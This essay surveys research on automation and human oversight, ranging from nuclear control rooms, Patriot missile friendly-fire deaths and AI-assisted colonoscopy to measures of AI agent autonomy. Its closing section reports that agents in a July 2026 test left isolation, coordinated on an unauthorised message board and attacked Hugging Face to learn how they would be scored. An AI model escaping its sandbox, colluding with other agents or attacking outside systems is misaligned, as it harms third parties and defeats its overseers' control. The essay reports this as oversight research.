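Leaving the final action to people may also help them monitor other parts of the system. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which a computer found and identified a target while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task in this arrangement than under full automation. They also made fewer tracking errors with either partial or full automation than with manual control.

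Onnasch and her co-authors recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever poor recovery would be a serious problem. They doubted the rule that a medium level of automation is best, because every increase, even from a low level, seemed to bring some risk along with its benefits.

However, the results do not isolate the effect of the task set, because the degree of automation rises both when software takes on another task and when it stops waiting for approval. Endsley and Kiris also changed both the machine's share of the decision and the human's power over it. Their results and the meta-analysis are therefore evidence about taking work and authority away from people together, as designers often do.

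### Nuclear operators who kept up

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that these findings apply to complex workplaces. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. None of the four recorded the predicted loss of awareness or worse performance after a failure, although they did not all measure both. One of the four had six participants and another had three in each condition, so these two could easily have missed a real effect, and the meta-analysis would have counted the result as a tie.

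Jamieson and Skraaning also reanalysed four earlier experiments in full-scale simulators of nuclear control rooms, in a talk titled *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). In the most ambitious experiment, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when the operators had lost track, and specialists examined 17 probable cases. They did not find the expected decline in performance. However, the experiment was exploratory and also varied staffing, displays and the difficulty of the scenarios.

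A 1998 experiment raised doubts about whether anyone can measure the amount of automation in a real plant. Three specialists had classified six scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the classifications by counting how often automatic devices were active, timing them, and subtracting the work that people did in their place. The results varied so much with the method of calculation that they could support almost any classification. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the level of automation and the work itself seem inseparable in real life. But the experiment could not have separated them, because the original researchers had deliberately let the two vary together to keep the scenarios realistic, and an engineer can still automate one valve without changing the rest of a plant.

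The other two experiments, both from 2002, tested software that helped operators follow procedures. In a French simulator, greater automation made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on awareness, workload or performance when something failed. The participants are described as mostly engineers working alone in one part of the talk, but as licensed operators in another. Using the software was optional.

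*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports the other experiment in full. Licensed operating crews carried out realistic procedures by hand and with three degrees of automation. Contrary to the lumberjack prediction, the crews' awareness increased with the degree of automation. The researchers found no effect on workload or on performance when something failed. They advised designers to be cautious about applying predictions from simple tasks to complex work.

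### Did the nuclear experiment test the right failure?

Wickens, Onnasch, Manzey and a fourth colleague replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). Their main objection was that the failure occurred in the plant, where a valve did not close, and not in the procedure software, which kept working. They argued that more help with managing faults might well improve people's response to a fault. A test of the lumberjack effect would require the software itself to disappear or recommend a wrong step.

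This objection is strong, but the experiment is still relevant. Operators use such software partly to deal with faults in the plant, so a designer would want to know that more automation did not make them worse at it. But Bainbridge, like Endsley and Kiris, was concerned about people who suddenly have to do a machine's job, whereas the crews with the stuck valve still had the machine's help.

The measure of awareness was also unusual. Operators rated how important various plant measurements were, and Wickens and colleagues argued that this partly tested their general knowledge. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Operators also gave the ratings at the end of each scenario, when the crew might have already worked out what was wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning had pointed out in their talk that the measure responded to differences between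 scenarios and had worked well in another experiment. The measure is therefore informative, but it does not show what the crews knew when the valve stuck.

The crews' own ratings fit the lumberjack effect better. Crews reported more difficulty staying in the loop as automation increased, a statistically significant trend. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings less weight because the crews' measured performance had not declined. Both results could be right if the crews noticed they were losing track and worked harder to catch up.

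Wickens and colleagues also cautioned that eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference in how people respond to failure, especially if crews vary a lot. Every scenario also involved a stuck valve, so the crews may have expected trouble after the first one. Because the experiment did not measure routine performance, it could not show whether any routine benefit came with a drawback.

In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and continued to warn designers that evidence for the lumberjack effect was lacking in complex workplaces. Wickens and his colleagues accepted that the shortage of real operators was a weakness of the meta-analysis, and said it was an open question whether the meta-analysis applied to such workplaces. They also noted that aviation accident reports often cite loss of awareness as a possible cause. Those reports show that experienced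 professionals can lose awareness, but not how often automation caused or prevented the loss.

If the nuclear crews were less vulnerable than students, expertise is one possible reason. Another is that they worked on a checklist with apparently little else competing for their attention, whereas a driver or pilot may have several things to do. The meta-analysis did not find that the number of tasks mattered, but it had too few experiments to rule out an effect. Good displays may also help. Wickens wrote in 2013 that the trade-off was "far from inevitable", and suggested that intuitive displays and training people to "expect the unexpected" could reduce it. A better test would give licensed crews other work to do, make the procedure software fail once without warning, and compare their recovery across several degrees of automation.

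### Doctors who had worked with AI

Even that experiment would reveal little about how professional skill changes over months. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, published in 2025 by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, provides some evidence. Four centres in Poland had introduced AI that highlights possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The doctor still moved the camera, judged what it showed and decided what to remove.

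The researchers looked at doctors' colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. In the later period, the examination date determined whether the doctor used AI. The main measure was the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

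| Examinations | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, 39 more than they did. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and other factors.

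The doctors may have become used to the AI's prompts and searched less carefully without them. But the study was observational, and other things may have changed between the two periods. The centres performed 795 examinations in the first three-month period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so doctors may have been busier or more tired. The detection rate with AI in the second period was also lower than the rate without it in the first. If the AI was helping at all, something else had lowered detection, which could have been a loss of skill, a heavier workload or patients with fewer adenomas.

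A randomised trial could separate these explanations by giving some doctors regular access to AI and others none, then testing both groups without it and retesting them later. If detection recovered after a few days without AI, the cause would more likely be a change in attention than a lasting loss of skill. The Polish study covered only three months of exposure, so it cannot show whether the decline would continue, level off or reverse.

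The AI in this study helped with information and left the action to the doctor, which the meta-analysis suggests is the safer arrangement. If the AI did cause the decline, keeping people in charge of the final decision is not enough to preserve the skills they need to make that decision. The laboratory experiments could not have detected this kind of loss, because most of their participants were students who had only just learned the task.

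Bainbridge suggested letting operators control a plant by hand briefly in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. After AI was introduced in the Polish centres, doctors still performed 47% of examinations without it, but detection in those examinations fell. Regular manual work may therefore need to include feedback, such as a second examiner who shows doctors what they missed. Simulators can provide that feedback, but they cannot reproduce faults nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than specific responses. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would rarely have to step in.

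## What has to change when human control is loosened?

Even when people keep their skills, organisations often want them to supervise less, because supervision is expensive or the machine works too fast for it. The machine's mistakes then go uncorrected for longer. To keep the expected harm the same, the organisation has to use a more capable machine or give the machine a narrower job.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, uses the term "damage potential" for the harm that a failing machine could do before someone corrects it. It depends on the hazard of the task and its surroundings, the machine's speed, and how long a human takes to step in. A rough formula combines these with the chance of failure:

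expected loss per hour = failures per hour × minutes before correction × actions per minute × loss per wrong action

Suppose a shop uses a program to pay refunds, and about once in 1,000 hours it starts making two $100 payments a minute to people who aren't owed refunds. An employee who watches constantly stops it within a minute, so each failure costs $200, or an average of $0.20 per hour. If the employee checks only once an hour, the wrong payments continue for about 30 minutes on average, and each failure costs $6,000, or $6 per hour. To bring the average back to $0.20, the shop could use a program that fails once in 30,000 hours or let the program handle only refunds of about $3. It could also cap the total paid between checks. A weapon's limited ammunition acts as a similar cap.

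The average loss doesn't show whether the losses happen separately or all at once. A program used by a hundred shops might fail in all of them in the same hour and lose them $600,000 in total. Scharre advises militaries to consider the damage that all the autonomous weapons of one type could do together, because they share any flaw in their software.

A more capable machine may not fully make up for lost supervision, because people may find its behavior harder to predict, as Scharre did with his Nest thermostat. He also reports that eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Everyone knew about the line, but testing had not revealed its effect on the software.

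### When attacks arrive too fast

If ten missiles will hit a ship together in 50 seconds and the crew needs 20 seconds to approve each shot, it can approve only two shots before they hit. This is why the crews of Aegis, Patriot and similar defences may supervise the firing instead of approving each shot. According to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, Aegis and Patriot can still work this way under defined conditions.

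When militaries loosen human control over a weapon, they compensate by narrowing its task. People write the firing rules in advance, and Scharre and Horowitz found that these weapons defended only vehicles and bases with people in them and attacked only objects, meaning missiles, rockets or aircraft. The people on site also keep some control, because they can override the machine's hardware if its software fails or an enemy attacks it. These limits make many errors less harmful, but an aircraft counts as an object even when it has people on board.

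Patriot crews can choose between two modes. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he recalls learning from one of the manufacturer's engineers that the automatic mode's firing logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space.

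Safeguard would have operated in a nuclear war, when commanders would tolerate very high risks, and in a part of the sky with few other objects to misidentify. Patriot used the same logic lower down, among friendly aircraft, where misidentification was more likely. The Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. But Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War left too little time for semi-automatic operation, so crews switched to automatic, and the Army kept relying on that mode afterwards. It had loosened human control over a task that was, in one important respect, harder than the one engineers had written the logic for.

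### The Patriot deaths of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. US batteries engaged 11 targets in all, and the other nine were ballistic missiles (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). A Defense Science Board task force (2005) judged that eight of the nine missile engagements had succeeded and that the ninth probably had, so Patriot did its main job well.

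But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each missile that Patriot engaged. With about 60 batteries deployed, the task force estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With two million observations and a one-in-a-million chance that each would lead to a mistaken shot, the batteries would shoot down two friendly aircraft on average. A system can therefore identify friendly aircraft correctly almost every time and still be wrong in 2 of its 11 engagements. The task force found that crews ran Patriot largely automatically and had learned to trust its software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

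One of the two aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence. They had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

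They also had little information with which to question it. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and were broad enough to fit an aircraft descending to land. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that the aircraft's crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification system that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery's crew could not see the wider airspace. The inquiry listed this isolation as "autonomous" operation, another sense of the word, in which the soldiers rather than the machine work without outside control.

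American Forces Press Service reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) that the US military's investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules. The crew had the formal power to hold fire and a minute to use it, but their training, rules and information gave them little reason to do so.

Commanders then tried to tighten control by having batteries put their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Electromagnetic interference later made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer at battalion level gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and its missile hit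 a US Navy F/A-18. The new safeguard depended on someone remembering, under pressure, that readying a launcher would also let it fire.

Hawley traces both shootings to earlier decisions. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified the objects it detected, but the crews' training did not include this information. Over 25 years the crews' job had gradually changed from operating the weapon to supervising it, but the Army still trained them in fixed routines and put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing reported in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003), Patriot officers had also spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. Hawley is not neutral, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, but the British inquiry and the Defense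 Science Board also describe crews trained to trust the system.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get authorisation, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Its crews did not fire again, and luckily no more missiles came. The Defense Science Board recommended a less drastic change: giving operators more oversight of the system's major actions, supported by new software, displays and training.

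### How many approvals can people handle?

An AI agent that does office work can also outpace its supervisors. Suppose an agent takes 120 actions an hour and a person needs two minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all takes 240 minutes per hour, which requires four full-time reviewers. If the agent becomes four times as fast, the company needs 16. Both figures are minimums, because they leave no time for breaks or sudden rushes.

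Hiring more reviewers helps only if they can review different actions at the same time. If each action depends on the result of the previous one, an agent that waits for approval can take at most 30 actions an hour, no matter how many reviewers the company has or how fast the agent is.

The company could instead review fewer actions or slow the agent down. To compare these options, suppose that 24 of the fast agent's 480 actions per hour are consequential, such as deleting records or paying suppliers, and that one action in 100 is wrong, whatever its type. Suppose also that a wrong consequential action costs $1,000, any other mistake costs $10, and reviewers catch 80% of the mistakes in the actions they review, in time to prevent any harm.

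| Arrangement | Actions per hour | Reviewers needed | Expected loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 480 | 0 | $286 |
| Approve every action | 480 | 16 | $57 |
| Check a random tenth of actions | 480 | 1.6 | $263 |
| Approve only consequential actions | 480 | 0.8 | $94 |
| Slow the agent and approve every action | 120 | 4 | $14 |

Requiring approval only for consequential actions prevents about two-thirds of the loss and takes less than one full-time reviewer. Requiring it for everything would take about 15 more people, who together would save only another $37 an hour. The 80% catch rate is also optimistic for a reliable agent, because people tend to stop checking when they rarely find mistakes.

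The selective approach works only if the software that decides when to call a person sorts actions correctly. If it misses half of the consequential ones, the expected loss roughly doubles, to $190 an hour. Looser control therefore requires capability in this software too. If the software judges actions one at a time, it may also overlook harm that builds up, as when an agent deletes a customer database record by record.

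Random checks prevent little harm directly, because reviewers never see nine in ten mistakes. They are more useful for detecting that an agent has begun to malfunction. If a fault made 20% of the agent's actions wrong, reviewers would catch the first one after an average of about six checks, or eight minutes. By then the agent would have taken about 60 actions, 12 of them wrong.

If the company slows the agent, four reviewers are still enough, but the agent does a quarter of the work, and the loss per action is no lower than when 16 people approve everything at full speed. A compromise is to delay only the actions that are hard to undo, for example by holding each payment for an hour so that someone can cancel it.

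### Taking the driver out of the taxi

A company that runs driverless taxis removes the person best placed to correct each car, and a passenger with access to the brake is a poor substitute. Scharre argued that offering someone the wheel in dense traffic at motorway speed gives them only "the illusion of control", especially if they are not paying attention. An attentive person supervising a slow car, however, might add real protection.

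A company that loosens human control over a robotaxi can compensate, as Waymo does, by restricting the taxi's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to drive. This can reduce the hazard, since a failure on a closed track endangers far fewer people than one in a crowded street.

Restricting where and when a car drives can also make it more reliable without any change to its software. Suppose a car needs help once every 1,000 miles across a whole state, but only once every 20,000 miles on dry streets in one suburb that the company has mapped. If the company only lets the car drive in that suburb in dry weather, the car needs help one-twentieth as often per mile.

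A driverless taxi can also stop, which is not an option for a missile defence battery under attack. Pulling over when it cannot interpret a junction may end the failure before anyone intervenes, although stopping in a tunnel or in front of a fire engine creates a new hazard. If the company expands from a dry suburb to a city with heavy snow, its control over each taxi stays the same, but it has removed a restriction that made loose control acceptable. The suburb's safety record is weak evidence about the new city, so the company needs a more capable car, evidence from driving in snow, or a rule that keeps its taxis off the road when it snows.

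### Does tighter control improve decisions?

Keeping a person in charge reduces errors only if that person corrects more than they introduce. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) by combining 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results roughly show what organisations gain or lose by leaving that decision to a person.

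The table gives their results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A positive value means that people and AI together did better.

| People and AI together, compared with | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |
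| The better of the two, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in tasks that involved creating content | +0.19 |

AI usually helped people, but where AI alone outperformed people alone, adding a person to the AI usually made the results worse. The gain in creative tasks was not statistically significant, though the difference between creative tasks and decisions was.

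One set of experiments shows the pattern clearly, because the researchers used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In every 100 reviews, people therefore overruled four more right answers than wrong ones. In classifying images of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81%, and the two together 90%. People must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes in every 100 images. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

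If these findings are right, tighter control improves decisions most where the machine is weak, and may start to harm them once the machine outperforms its supervisor. But the meta-analysis concerns average performance. A bank might accept a reviewer who wrongly blocks several good payments a day but occasionally stops a ruinous one. Organisations may also keep a person in charge for legal or ethical reasons.

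Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new, and found the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also included AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The data may contain errors, because AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

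In the newer studies, people and AI did better together when they handled separate parts of the task. In 2024, only three experiments had divided the work in advance, and their results were inconclusive. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the newer finding as a hypothesis to test, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. If the finding holds, an organisation could improve results by giving a person full control of the parts they do best instead of a veto over everything.

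People might also learn to use a veto better. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that most of the research neglected features that help people learn, such as telling them whether they had been right. Studies that gave such feedback had somewhat better combined human–AI results, though the evidence is tentative. Hawley similarly recommends that Patriot crews learn from difficult cases when to trust the system and when to question it.

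### Giving up the steering to choose the target

Scharre and Horowitz claim that guided weapons have increased human control, and a calculation helps to explain why. Suppose an unguided bomb has a 2% chance of hitting a particular building. A commander who wants a 90% chance of at least one hit has to drop 114 bombs, and about 112 will land elsewhere. If a guided bomb has an 80% chance, two are enough. The commander has delegated the steering to the bomb, but the choice of building now determines far more of what the attack destroys.

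Militaries can now aim at a single floor of a building. Scharre and Horowitz note that some human rights groups have suggested that bombing a city without precision-guided weapons could be a war crime. On that view, refusing to automate a weapon's steering would be the less responsible choice.

Control here means getting the result a person intended, rather than being able to intervene. The argument is persuasive for weapons that people aim at a chosen target. It does not extend to the Harpy, because better homing only makes that weapon more likely to hit a radar that no person selected. Even an accurate guided bomb will hit the wrong building if the commander has bad intelligence. If precision makes governments more willing to bomb cities, total harm could rise even though each bomb lands where someone intended.

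## How have the three moved together in AI agents since 2025?

AI agents have changed on all three dimensions since 2025. They can now complete longer tasks, some of their users have stopped approving each step, and AI companies have delegated more of their own research to them. Nobody has published figures for all three on the same agents doing the same work, so any comparison has to combine separate measures. Most of the available data comes from capability benchmarks. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that such data may not reflect how much AI research has been automated, or whether people's ability to oversee it is keeping pace.

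### How long a task can an agent finish alone?

METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, produces one of the most widely cited measures of what agents can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task that an agent completes half the time. Length here means the time a human expert needs for the task. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times their successful attempts. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. One way to write that curve is:

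chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time), and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1 and *h* is 320 minutes, the agent would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 80 minutes and about 91% of those that take 32 minutes. Someone who wanted a 90% success rate before leaving an agent alone would therefore have to give it tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon.

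METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of several models in January with a larger set of tasks.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

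On these estimates, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. The faster rate depends partly on the choice of tasks, as the older task set gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024. METR also corrected a mistake in its calculations that March, so the January values are not exactly comparable with later ones.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent can do and harder ones that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so there was little evidence of where its ability ran out. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times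 for the rest.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accordingly reports METR's result for that model as "at least" 16 hours. Because this is only a lower bound, we can't tell from it whether growth sped up or slowed down after February.

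According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time horizon measures the difficulty of the task. People often mistake it for the length of time an agent can work by itself, but agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't depend on permission, so it stays the same whether an agent's owner leaves it running all night or approves every command.

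The tasks are also tidier than most work. Each is self-contained and has a clear test of success, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer with little background could do in two hours. The horizon also averages over tasks on which the agent's success varies widely. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A supervisor could leave the agent alone on the first group and do the second without it, but couldn't work out from the horizon alone which tasks belong to which group.

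OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, proposes that developers compare models by *perplexity*, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is below 0.8 for the company's newest models. Perplexity doesn't depend on a supply of hard tasks, so it could track progress in the underlying models after METR's tasks become too easy. But it is an even less direct measure of how an agent behaves at work, because it describes the model before developers train it for particular uses and connect it to tools.

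### How closely do people supervise their agents?

The best published data on control comes from Anthropic's study of its own customers, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The study used whole sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. Claude classified the data because privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting it directly.

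Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, but the longest stretches grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and people returned from the holidays to work projects. The evidence that agents are working alone for longer therefore covers a tiny share of use over about three months.

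The study also compared new users with experienced ones. Claude Code requires approval for each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Stretches of work that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Some users move from in the loop to on the loop as they gain experience. Anthropic argues that they still oversee the agent, because they interrupt it more often while it is working. Someone who approves every action seldom needs to interrupt, since they can refuse an action before it happens.

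The interruption rate is a poor measure of effective control, however, because nobody knows how often users should have interrupted. Interrupting 9% of stretches could be excellent supervision if something went wrong in 10% of them, but if something went wrong in 30%, users missed most of the problems. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder work.

The two groups probably also contain different kinds of people. Anthropic's study, published on 18 February 2026, included only users who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Automatic approval passed 40% at 750 sessions, and anyone who had reached that point had averaged about five sessions a day. People who use an agent that much may have trusted it more from the start. A better test would follow the same people over time and leave out those who soon stopped using the agent.

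In the sample of tool calls, some human involvement was visible in 87% of calls for the simplest work, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls for very complex work, such as writing a compiler. Complex work takes many steps, so approving each one becomes impractical. Experienced users may also bring more of the complex work. Across all calls, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. That figure is probably too high, because Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that some recorded human involvement where there was none.

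The agent's own behavior also affects human control. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped itself more often than users stopped it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), while only 11% of its stops were to request approval or confirmation. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments.

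### Is there a gap between ability and latitude?

Anthropic concludes that agents could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". It contrasts METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours with Claude Code's longest stretches of work, which lasted about 42 minutes.

Anthropic warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable. Five hours is how long a person would take, while 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. An agent that worked seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes. Since METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people, much of the apparent gap could be a difference in speed. Most owners would also have good reason to check an agent that fails half the time.

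Other evidence also supports the overhang. The longest stretches grew smoothly across model releases, and Anthropic reasons that they would have jumped each time if capability alone set their length. Among the company's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3. However, the success rate covers only the hardest tasks and the interventions cover all sessions, so the staff may simply have been giving it a different mix of work.

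### The work that Claude "leads"

For the task set, Anthropic has published a prototype measure of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. The Anthropic R&D Automation Index uses a six-level scale developed by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduced the index together with measures of oversight and computing power.

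At AL0, people use no AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 "collaborates", meaning it can perform large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5 it would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution with nobody involved.

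Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic's own models rated the work from the company's internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. If Claude tends to overstate its part in a project, or if newer versions judge the same records more generously, the ratings could rise without any change in who does the work.

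Like several other autonomy scales for agents, this one combines the three dimensions. In moving from AL3 to AL4, people delegate more of the task and supervise the AI instead of directing it closely, and the level definitions also describe what the AI can do. The rise from under 1% to 26% is therefore good evidence of a large change, but it can't be separated into changes in delegated tasks and changes in human control.

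Claude's share of tasks can also grow without people leading fewer of them. Suppose a company has 100 research tasks of equal weight, and Claude leads one of them. The staff then start 34 extra experiments that they would never have had time for, all led by Claude. Claude now leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26%, and people still lead the same 99. An index that included the number of tasks as well as the share would distinguish this case from one in which Claude replaces people.

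Agents have taken on more work outside the AI companies too. The share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025, according to a later Anthropic study of Claude Code. This measure is cruder than the index, but it doesn't depend on an AI system's judgement of who led the work.

### OpenAI's research intern

In the same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) made a similar claim, announcing that the company had, by its own measurements, an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes capability (days of work), tasks (well-defined ones) and control (human direction), so a system that changed on any of the three could stop being an intern.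 OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes that as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision.

The company also published data on how much help its agents need. It used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded at researchers' requests, and grouped the requests by how long a person would have taken. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

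METR had estimated by then that the best models could finish 12-hour tasks without help about half the time. The two findings can both be true, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and a definite end, while a researcher may change their mind halfway through. People also intervene when the agent isn't failing. When people interrupted Claude Code, 32% did so to correct it or supply missing technical context, but others had already received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. OpenAI's figure measures how often people stepped in, but not how often the agent would have failed if they hadn't.

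Researchers' use of agents nevertheless grew quickly. Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than its people worked. By mid-August, there were 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. Researchers have other work, but even if they spent all their time supervising agents, they would have only about 19 minutes for each hour of an agent's work.

OpenAI's agents had taken over a lot of work. They were writing code for experiments and infrastructure, monitoring runs and giving technical help. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with technical problems, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a minimal part of what agents produced, and people still set the priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

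### When agents leave the assigned task

The tasks people delegate to agents show what the agents do only if the agents keep to those tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant the roughly 1,200 agents to work in isolation. METR investigated and reported in August that they had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that they attacked mainly to find out how the test would score them.

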